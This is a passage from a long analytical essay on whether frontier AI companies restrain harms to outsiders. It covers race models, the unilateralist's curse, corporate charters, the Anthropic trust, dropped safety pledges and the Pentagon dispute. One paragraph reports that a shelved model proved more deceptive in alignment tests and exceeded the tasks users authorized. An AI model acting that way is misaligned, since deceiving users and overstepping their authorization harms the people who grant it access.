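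His argument is more qualified than the five steps. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do good things such as setting an example of careful testing, doing alignment research on the most capable models and publishing it, showing the public when models behave alarmingly, and arguing for the right regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that this thought experiment has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any story in which the company does the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

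Carlsmith also separates the value of a company from the value of working there. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, one more person pushing it in a better direction could still help. This supports an individual's decision to join but gives the company no reason to build faster.

Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is the replacement argument, that someone else might build it anyway. One reply is that every company that reasons this way contributes to the race, so each should act as it wants all of them to act. Carlsmith answers that some developers apparently intend to build it whatever anyone else does, and a good example won't change their minds. He still thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident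 that it would. He kept the equity the company offered him, but acknowledges that it could distort his judgement.

The claim that a leading company can influence others has some support. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, years of racing would gain a few weeks of extra caution. Zarkesh doubts that the company can influence others, because it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them.

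Nate Soares raises a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*." A developer that says it would stop if the others did should be trying very hard to make them stop. Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders are not trying hard enough. He points to a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject.

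Soares's objection suggests a way to tell whether a developer is using the replacement argument sincerely or as an excuse. Suppose a developer sells surveillance software to a repressive government, arguing that a less scrupulous firm would otherwise get the contract. A sincere developer should welcome a law that forbids both firms to sell, because the rival could then no longer take its place. If the developer opposes the law, it probably wanted the contract and used the argument as an excuse.

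By this standard Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei has published principles for legislation that would also bind his own company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz judges that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He concludes more broadly that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

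### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

If the danger depends on the least careful developer, Anthropic could be the most careful one without making the world much safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analyzes the effects of competition in this case.

Each of N players chooses a number x, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. A player's chance of winning is its own xᵅ divided by the sum of everyone's xᵅ, where α measures how far a technical advantage decides the outcome. When α is near zero, everyone has about the same chance, and when it is very large, the strongest player almost always wins. The probability of a catastrophe, F(x), depends only on the highest x anyone chooses. A catastrophe gives every player a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner receives a prize worth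 π, which can differ between players, and the losers get nothing.

A player who is more cautious than the rest can loosen its restrictions to their level without adding to the danger, because the riskiest player has already determined it. Doing so raises the cautious player's chance of winning. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own choice alone, everyone therefore has the same x. Going beyond that common level does add to the danger, so x may stay below its maximum. The player who values winning most is the first to find the extra danger worth it, so whether a level can last depends only on that player, however scrupulous the others are.

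The resulting danger can be large even when nobody values winning very much. Suppose two players each value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to x. By Polborn's formula, the lowest chance of catastrophe that can last is about 7% when α is 3 and about 42% when α is 30. As long as the prize is worth no more than survival, two rivals are the worst case, because with more of them a slight loosening of restrictions is less likely to turn a loss into a win.

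Polborn suggests that the catastrophe could also stand for rapid mass unemployment, but he still treats it as a disaster for the players. The following extension, to harm that spares them, is not in his paper. Let a catastrophe do harm H to outsiders only, and let the winner keep its prize whether or not the catastrophe happens. A developer's payoff is then its chance of winning times π, minus aHF(x), the expected harm to outsiders weighted by its concern for them. By going slightly beyond a common level x, the developer raises its expected prize at the rate απ(N − 1)/(N²x), and it raises the harm that it counts at the rate aHF′(x), where F′(x) is how fast the risk grows with x. A common level can hold only if, for every developer,

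απ(N − 1)/(N²x) ≤ aHF′(x)

This is hardest to satisfy for the developer with the highest ratio of π to a, so that developer decides. It may be unusually greedy or unusually callous, and the effect is the same. If risk again rises in proportion to x, the lowest chance of catastrophe that can hold is

F = απ(N − 1)/(N²aH)

Take two developers, a prize of $40 billion, a harm of $1 trillion and an α of 2. The formula reduces to 0.02/a, with the smaller of the two concern weights as a. (With two developers and proportional risk, meeting the condition is enough for an equilibrium. With more than two, a developer might still gain from a large jump in x even though a small step doesn't pay.)

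| Concern weights of the two developers | Lowest chance of catastrophe that can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2% |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 5% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 20% |
| 1 and 0.1 | 20% |

When the less caring developer gives others a weight of 0.1, the risk is 20% whether its rival is moderately or extremely altruistic. If one developer gives others no weight, no risk level below the maximum can be sustained. In Polborn's version, the risk to its own life can somewhat restrain even a player who cares about nobody else, but that restraint disappears when the catastrophe spares the players.

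The five-step argument makes things worse because it adds to the altruist's prize. Suppose a developer believes the world would be better off by W if it won rather than its rival. It values winning at π + aW, so its ratio of prize to concern is π/a + W. Caring more shrinks π/a but leaves W unchanged. If the saintly developer in the example, which cares about strangers as much as about itself, has a W of $500 billion, its ratio becomes $540 billion, against $400 billion for the rival with a weight of 0.1. The saintly developer is now the more reckless of the two, and its conviction that it must win for strangers' sake raises the lowest risk that can hold from 20%, the level its callous rival would have settled for, to 27%.

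These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody knows α, and W is whatever the developer believes it to be. The mechanism also fits some harms better than others. A militia looking for help with an attack will use the least guarded model it can get, and a repressive government will buy from whichever firm agrees to sell, so the most permissive developer largely determines the danger. Job losses fit less well, because each company's sales add to them, so one company's restraint could prevent some. The model also leaves out persuasion. A careful company can lower the risk if it can change the law or its rivals' minds, but only to the extent that it influences the most reckless developer.

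### Well-meaning developers and honest mistakes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes how things can go wrong in a group whose members all want to do good and can each act alone. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Publication might help people prepare defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everybody knows about it.

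When any member of a group can take a step alone, whether it is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate of its value. Every estimate contains some error, and the most optimistic one is the most likely to be too high. Suppose a step is harmful, and each of five well-meaning AI companies has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten companies, it would be 89%.

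AI companies probably tend to make the same mistakes, because they hire from the same universities, read the same research and poach one another's staff. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that anyone went ahead would be just 20%. The true chance is presumably between that and the figure for independent errors, so additional companies add less danger than the simple calculation implies.

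Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the fact that others who are equally well informed and well meaning have chosen not to act. They could share and discuss their evidence, or act only if most of the group would agree. In the example of five companies, requiring a majority would cut the chance of taking the harmful step from 67% to about 6%. The rule can also block a step that would have done good, so it is most attractive when a mistake would be severe and irreversible.

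The recommendation requires a developer to accept that its rivals' doubts might be well founded, which is difficult for a company that justifies leading the race by saying its rivals can't be trusted. When a rival declines to release a capability, such a company thinks the rival has fallen behind, even though it may have noticed a danger. Zarkesh's complaint about cynicism is therefore also about safety, because a company that discounts its competitors' judgement loses one of the few checks on its own.

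### Experiments on "someone else would do it anyway"

All this assumes that developers believe the replacement argument and act on it. Experiments give some idea of how readily ordinary people do.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have gassed them. The experimenters paid to keep the spared mice alive. Of the participants who decided alone, 45.9% took the money. Others were sellers who each had a mouse in their care and could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20. If they made a deal, the mouse died. The share of sellers willing to trade for €10 or less was 72.2% in a market with one seller and one buyer, and 75.9% in a market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

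The replacement argument doesn't seem to explain most of this increase. A seller in the large market could tell themselves that if they refused, the buyer would find another seller and another mouse would die. A seller who faced a single buyer had no such excuse, because refusing was certain to save a life, yet most of the increase had already occurred with a single buyer. Falk and Szech also suggest that two traders share the guilt, that each sees the other is willing, and that haggling over a price draws attention away from the mouse.

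Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir, in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), challenged the conclusion that markets were responsible. They reproduced the original difference, but pointed out that the traders had repeated opportunities to trade while the people deciding alone had chosen only once. They then added treatments that separated trading from repetition, and found that repetition caused the erosion. AI companies decide whether to release a new model several times a year, so if the finding carries over, a developer's scruples may wear down from one release to the next even without a competitor.

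*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), a later paper by Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech, isolates the replacement argument more cleanly. It compared people who decided alone about one mouse with people in groups of eight who decided at the same time about eight mice. Each group member could take money or refuse it, and all eight mice died if even one member took it. Significantly more people took the money in the groups. The researchers also asked participants how likely their own decision was to change the outcome, and found that these beliefs were a main cause of the difference. A second experiment, which involved charity instead of mice, showed the same effect, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment.

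In such a group the replacement argument is very nearly correct. If each of the eight members behaved like the people who decided alone in 2013, the chance that all of them would refuse the money would be less than 1%. A member who takes the money can truthfully say that the mice would almost certainly have died anyway. The mice therefore nearly always die, even though more than half of the members would have saved one if they had decided alone. Members predict one another's choices accurately, and acting on those predictions helps make them come true, so better information wouldn't change the outcome. A rule that no mouse could die unless everyone consented would save most of the groups' mice, even if the members cared no more about the mice than before.

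The excuse that someone else would do it anyway works better in some settings than in others. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested whether people take a selfish action more readily when someone else could take it if they don't. People did so when no social norm marked the action as immoral, but when such a norm existed, a possible replacement made no difference. A company that sold surveillance software to a police force known for torture would violate such a norm, and "someone else would have sold it" would sound like a poor defence. The AI industry has no comparable norm against training a more capable model than anyone has trained before, so a developer who says that a rival would have done it next month can expect many colleagues to agree.

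## Company charters and safety pledges, and what labs have given up to keep them

A company can adopt its own rule against a harmful act even when its industry has no such norm. Frontier developers have written such rules into charters, share structures and safety policies. These rules should hold even when managers' concern for strangers weakens or a rival looks ready to do the harmful act itself. Whether they do depends mostly on who can enforce them and how easily the company can change them.

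### How a promise binds a company

Suppose that breaking a promise would cost the developer K, in lawsuits, lost customers and staff who resign. K comes off the private gain in the decision rule, so when all the victims are outsiders, concern stops the project if

a > (G − K) / (pH − B)

The earlier example had a gain of $10 billion, an expected harm of $100 billion and no benefit to others, so the threshold for the concern weight was 0.1. A K of $4 billion lowers it to 0.06. If K is more than $10 billion, even a developer who cares about nobody will keep its word.

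But a developer can often get out of a promise by amending it. If amending costs less than K, a profit-seeking developer will amend, so the formula should use the cost of amending instead of K. If a company can rewrite a promise in a blog post, the promise adds almost nothing to the company's existing scruples, even if breaking it would be ruinous.

A public benefit corporation looks firmer than that, because its purpose is written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

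That wording covers outsiders but gives them no way to enforce it. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, the price in the offering Anthropic closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Plenty of investment funds hold that much stock, but a villager whose power has gone out probably holds none.

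The public benefit corporation form is better at permitting restraint than at requiring it. It protects directors from lawsuits by angry investors when they put safety ahead of shareholder value, according to ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public square, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused the offer, but the form would not have required them to. A mission as broad as humanity's benefit is also much harder to measure than profit.

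### OpenAI's Charter and its restructuring

In the Charter it released in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

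OpenAI could lose nearly everything it has by keeping this promise. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and a company that distrusts its rivals will rarely find one that qualifies. The Charter gives outsiders no right to challenge that judgement.

OpenAI made a second, more concrete promise when it began taking investors' money in 2019. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became extremely valuable. By 2025 that had become plausible, and that October OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and still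 controls the company.

The nonprofit nearly lost that control. Under OpenAI's original plan, it would mainly have handed out grants, but the company dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. The memorandum that OpenAI later signed with California lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. It also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general own no shares in OpenAI, but its nonprofit status gave them the power to bargain for people outside the company, which the Charter alone would not have done.

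It is harder to say whether the committee will use its power. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone standing in for him, usually decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

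The nonprofit's directors have used their formal power against management once, when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within days. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how the directors would handle a dangerous model, but it shows that a legal right to overrule a chief executive can have little effect when employees and investors object.

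Private enforcement has fared worse. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. If a co-founder as rich as Musk couldn't get that question answered in court, a member of the public has little hope of doing so.

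### Who can overrule Anthropic

Anthropic tried to solve the enforcement problem by giving power to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees, holds a special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

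When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Trust formally kept its board majority. The seven co-founders jointly received a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them elect the other three directors. The public got the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google, which each own more than an eighth of the company, have no vote on general matters. Investors therefore can't vote out directors who sacrifice profit, which removes one of the most common reasons for a company to abandon its mission.

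For one designated seat among the Trust's four, the board's nominating committee can object to the Trust's choice of director, or to a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders elect three directors, so one sympathetic director among the Trust's four would give them a board majority, and employees could protect that director from removal. This may be why Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

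Employees might defend the mission more fiercely than the trustees would, because many of them joined for its sake. But they also own stock, and none of the people who would have to live with a harmful release abroad has a vote in either group.

The Trust's powers are narrow. Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can restrain the company only through their advice and the directors they choose. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, found nothing in the prospectus that clearly gives the board the final say on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. He calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

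It is also unclear how easily the Trust itself could be changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes a safeguard for investors under which a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, with the required supermajority growing as the technology became more powerful. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, looked for this mechanism in the company's charter shortly before the share sale and didn't find it. It is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published, so outsiders relying on the Trust can't check the terms for amending it.

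The same filing shows why restraint is likely to become more expensive. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, except to let outside evaluators in, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. According to Zinner, the company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing capacity. Of that, $70.7 billion is due within a year, or roughly $1.4 billion a week, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. But the share sale left it with about $117 billion in new cash, so a pause of several months wouldn't bankrupt it.

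Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This imbalance is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than it might seem, because securities law only requires a company to warn the people buying its shares.

Too few companies have tried anything like the Trust for anyone to know whether it works. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on mission guardians, meaning bodies inside a for-profit company that can override its investors. Only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had such guardians. Those at Ben & Jerry's ended up in open conflict with its owner, Unilever.

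### What nursing homes suggest about legal form

Nursing homes allow a much larger comparison, because nonprofit and for-profit homes do the same work in the same towns. Comondore and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant differences favoured the nonprofits in 40 studies and the for-profits in three, and the rest were mixed. Nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores.

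Shin-Yi Chou's *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (2002) bears more directly on harm to outsiders. Chou separated nursing home residents whose spouse or children visited soon after they moved in from those who had no such visitor. For-profit homes did worse than nonprofits mainly with the second group, who had no one to notice poor care. Most people harmed by an AI model abroad would be much like the residents without visitors, so Chou's result is a reason to think ownership could matter more for AI than the modest average differences suggest.

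These studies can't rule out that nonprofits attract different managers or healthier residents. They are also stronger evidence for nonprofits than for public benefit corporations, because a nonprofit home has no shareholders to pay, while Anthropic and OpenAI both have them.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google, which never changed its legal form, published its AI Principles in June 2018 after thousands of employees protested against a military contract. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Foreigners in war zones were among those with the most to gain from the list, which makes it one of the few industry pledges aimed directly at protecting outsiders.

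Google seems to have given up something for its AI principles at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. But Google also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the work. Since it might well have lost the contract anyway, it gave up much less than $10 billion by withdrawing.

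In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had pledged to avoid. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This was the replacement argument again, applied to countries. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they leave room for a good deal of military work. Google had made the pledge on its own and could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

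Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but, as ABC News notes, the motto was never legally binding.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. Keeping this promise would require an unusually large sacrifice, since the pause would come just when the company had something valuable to build.

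In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still says it would delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

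In an exchange with the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His case is stronger than it first looks, because a lone pause may add to the expected harm if a less careful rival is almost certain to build the same model (see the arithmetic in the previous section). Version 2 of the policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same danger threshold without them. So even before 2026, a careful reader would not have counted on Anthropic to pause in a close race.

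Still, the pledge existed to withstand competition, and the founders knew in 2023 that they had rivals. A commitment to pause that lapses when competitors keep going restrains a company only when it is comfortably ahead, which the leading American companies rarely are. Calvin also objected to a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker than the RSP and contained nothing binding about models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended that as flexibility too.

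Labs have also abandoned smaller promises. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI in 2024, and that the company announced personalized adverts in January 2026. He argues that voluntary principles persist until they become inconvenient, though he doesn't accuse these companies of bad faith.

### Scores for the White House commitments

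These are individual cases, and critics tend to collect the broken promises and overlook the ones that were kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It covers the sixteen companies that signed eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024 on model safety, security and public trust. It split the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the commitments' text, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each.

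A company scored 1 on an indicator only if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
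| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

A company that scored zero may still have kept its pledge without saying so, which is sensible for some security measures. Some high scores are misleading too. The average score for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models got the points automatically.

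Companies kept some commitments more than others. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, whose theft could endanger outsiders. The average score for that commitment was 17% according to the paper's abstract, or 22.9% according to its results section. These results roughly fit companies doing what they would have done anyway, although OpenAI and Anthropic did more than that.

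Companies outside AI have an even worse record with broad statements of purpose. In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a Business Roundtable statement that committed them to serve all their stakeholders, including workers and communities. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2020), Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that these companies had violated environmental and labour rules more often than other firms in the same industries and had paid more in penalties. That may be partly because regulators watch big, prominent companies more closely, and a firm with a poor record might sign because it means to improve. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita give a simpler reason to doubt the commitment. Of the 48 companies that told them who had approved the decision to sign, only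 one said that its board had.

### The Pentagon's terms

A pledge that a company has kept despite real losses is better evidence than any score. The clearest example began in February 2026, when the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The department responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries and had never given an American company. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic stood to lose far more than the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, because the label also discouraged defence contractors from using Claude. Its executives told a court that the company could lose billions of dollars in sales.

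Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington made another interim ruling, declining to suspend a related designation while it heard a separate challenge.

This case clearly meets two of the three conditions for restraint to count as evidence, because refusing was expensive and no law required it. The government was pressing Anthropic hard to sign. Anthropic did benefit afterward, as Claude reached the top of Apple's download chart within days and the company's reputation improved among the engineers it wants to hire. But it could hardly have counted on those benefits when it refused, and a chief executive who cared only about money would probably have signed.

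It is less clear whether this case meets the condition about outsiders. The first red line protects Americans, who include Anthropic's staff and a large share of its customers. It doesn't protect people in other countries, whom the Pentagon could presumably still watch using Claude. The second line protects people abroad more, since they are the most likely victims of an autonomous weapon. But Anthropic objected that its technology wasn't ready to choose targets and fire without a human, so the company may move this line as its models improve.

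The sacrifice also protected strangers less than its size suggests. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day. According to press reports that Abiri cites, American forces were still using Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets when they struck Iran shortly afterwards, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude encourages the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but the document played no part in the dispute, and the company has acknowledged that it doesn't necessarily apply to models built for the military. The restraint came from a contract and from a few executives who were willing to lose money over it.

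### Models that companies delayed or withheld

OpenAI's most visible act of restraint came in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story Reuters relayed, that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

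Shelving a finished flagship model in a close race is expensive, and Jain attributed the decision to OpenAI's own standards rather than an outside order. But a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions most endangers the customers who give it access to their files and accounts, and they can cancel their subscriptions or sue. OpenAI would therefore have had a strong commercial reason to hold the model back even if it cared nothing for anyone else. It also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost weeks of sales rather than the model's whole value.

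Anthropic's six-week training delay is ambiguous in a different way, as the opening section explained, because a badly aligned superintelligence would threaten the company's own staff. The delay may also have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments and other developers' training continue in the meantime. Anthropic's sacrifice is still evidence about its motive even if the effect is small, but the delay protects outsiders only through its effect.

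In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Many victims of misuse would be outsiders, and the company loses revenue for as long as the pause lasts. Similarly, in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, from the public and offered it to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. A delay like that benefits a hospital in a country where Anthropic has no customers, but it also benefits Anthropic's biggest customers and protects the company from being known as the supplier of the tool behind a famous attack.

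Amodei gave Calvin a list of costly choices that included the Mythos delay, the strong biological filters on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies is the closest match to the test case, a surveillance contract with a foreign government. The ban went further than American law required, and Anthropic has estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Some of those sales might well have helped Chinese police and soldiers. But the ban also denies Claude to competitors that might train their own models on its outputs, and it fits Anthropic's view that democracies must stay ahead in AI. A better test would be a profitable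 sale to a repressive government on friendly terms with the United States, because neither rivalry nor patriotism would give Anthropic a reason to refuse.

### Giving the money away

In another form of restraint, each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), though ABC News describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share, so one who fulfills the pledge will give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit. Those shares are worth about $70 billion at the same price.

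A lab that gives away the proceeds of a harmful project still causes the harm, and the money may go to none of the people who suffer it. A donation to malaria research doesn't restore power to a blacked-out city or free a dissident whom the police found with Claude's help.

For a founder who weighs harms against benefits, the pledge changes the calculation in a way that could go in either direction. Take the earlier example and treat the whole $10 billion gain as the founder's own. After an 80% pledge the founder keeps $2 billion, and $8 billion becomes a benefit to other people. With no other benefits, concern stops the project if

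a > 2 / (100 − 8)

A founder who will give most of the money away has less reason to take a terrible risk for it, so a much weaker concern for strangers is enough to stop them. The level of concern needed falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. This is the best argument for treating the pledges as a safeguard.

It assumes that a donated dollar does a dollar's worth of good. Philanthropists who choose their causes carefully often believe they can do far better, and sometimes they are right. A founder who thinks each donated dollar does $12.50 of good will value the $8 billion at $100 billion, as much as the expected harm. No amount of concern for strangers will then stop the project, because the founder expects to help them more by building it and donating the proceeds. A generous pledge can therefore remove the restraint on a founder who is confident in their giving, even though it would have restrained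 someone more modest.

The pledge also doesn't require the founders to give up goals other than money, such as winning the AI race or deciding how AI turns out. Their special voting share carries no claim on profits, and according to Lichtenberg, they could give away 98% of their stock and keep control.

Psychologists have suggested a further danger, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017). They hired more than 3,000 people online for a short transcription job in which it was easy to cheat, and told some of them that the employer would give money to charity. About 20% more of the workers cheated when the employer was charitable. The effect was strongest when the employer presented the donation as made on the workers' behalf, which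 suggests that workers felt entitled to cheat because of a good deed that had cost them nothing.

These workers cheated an employer on a small job, whereas the founders of an AI company discuss their decisions for months. The wider evidence for moral licensing is also weak. Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015) pooled 91 studies and found a small to moderate average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for publication bias, and their estimates ranged from about 0.18 down to zero. Anthropic's staff may be more prone to licensing than its founders, since they can take moral credit for a $70 billion fund without having given any of it.

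## Professional ethics among scientists and engineers

A company's founders and directors can rewrite its pledges, but not the rules of their employees' profession. If a builder asks a structural engineer to approve a beam that is too weak, she can reply that she could lose her licence for signing the drawing. The builder gains little by asking somebody else, because only licensed engineers can lawfully sign, and they would risk their licences too. This weakens the replacement argument, which holds that refusing is pointless because somebody else will do the job.

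### What makes a professional duty bind

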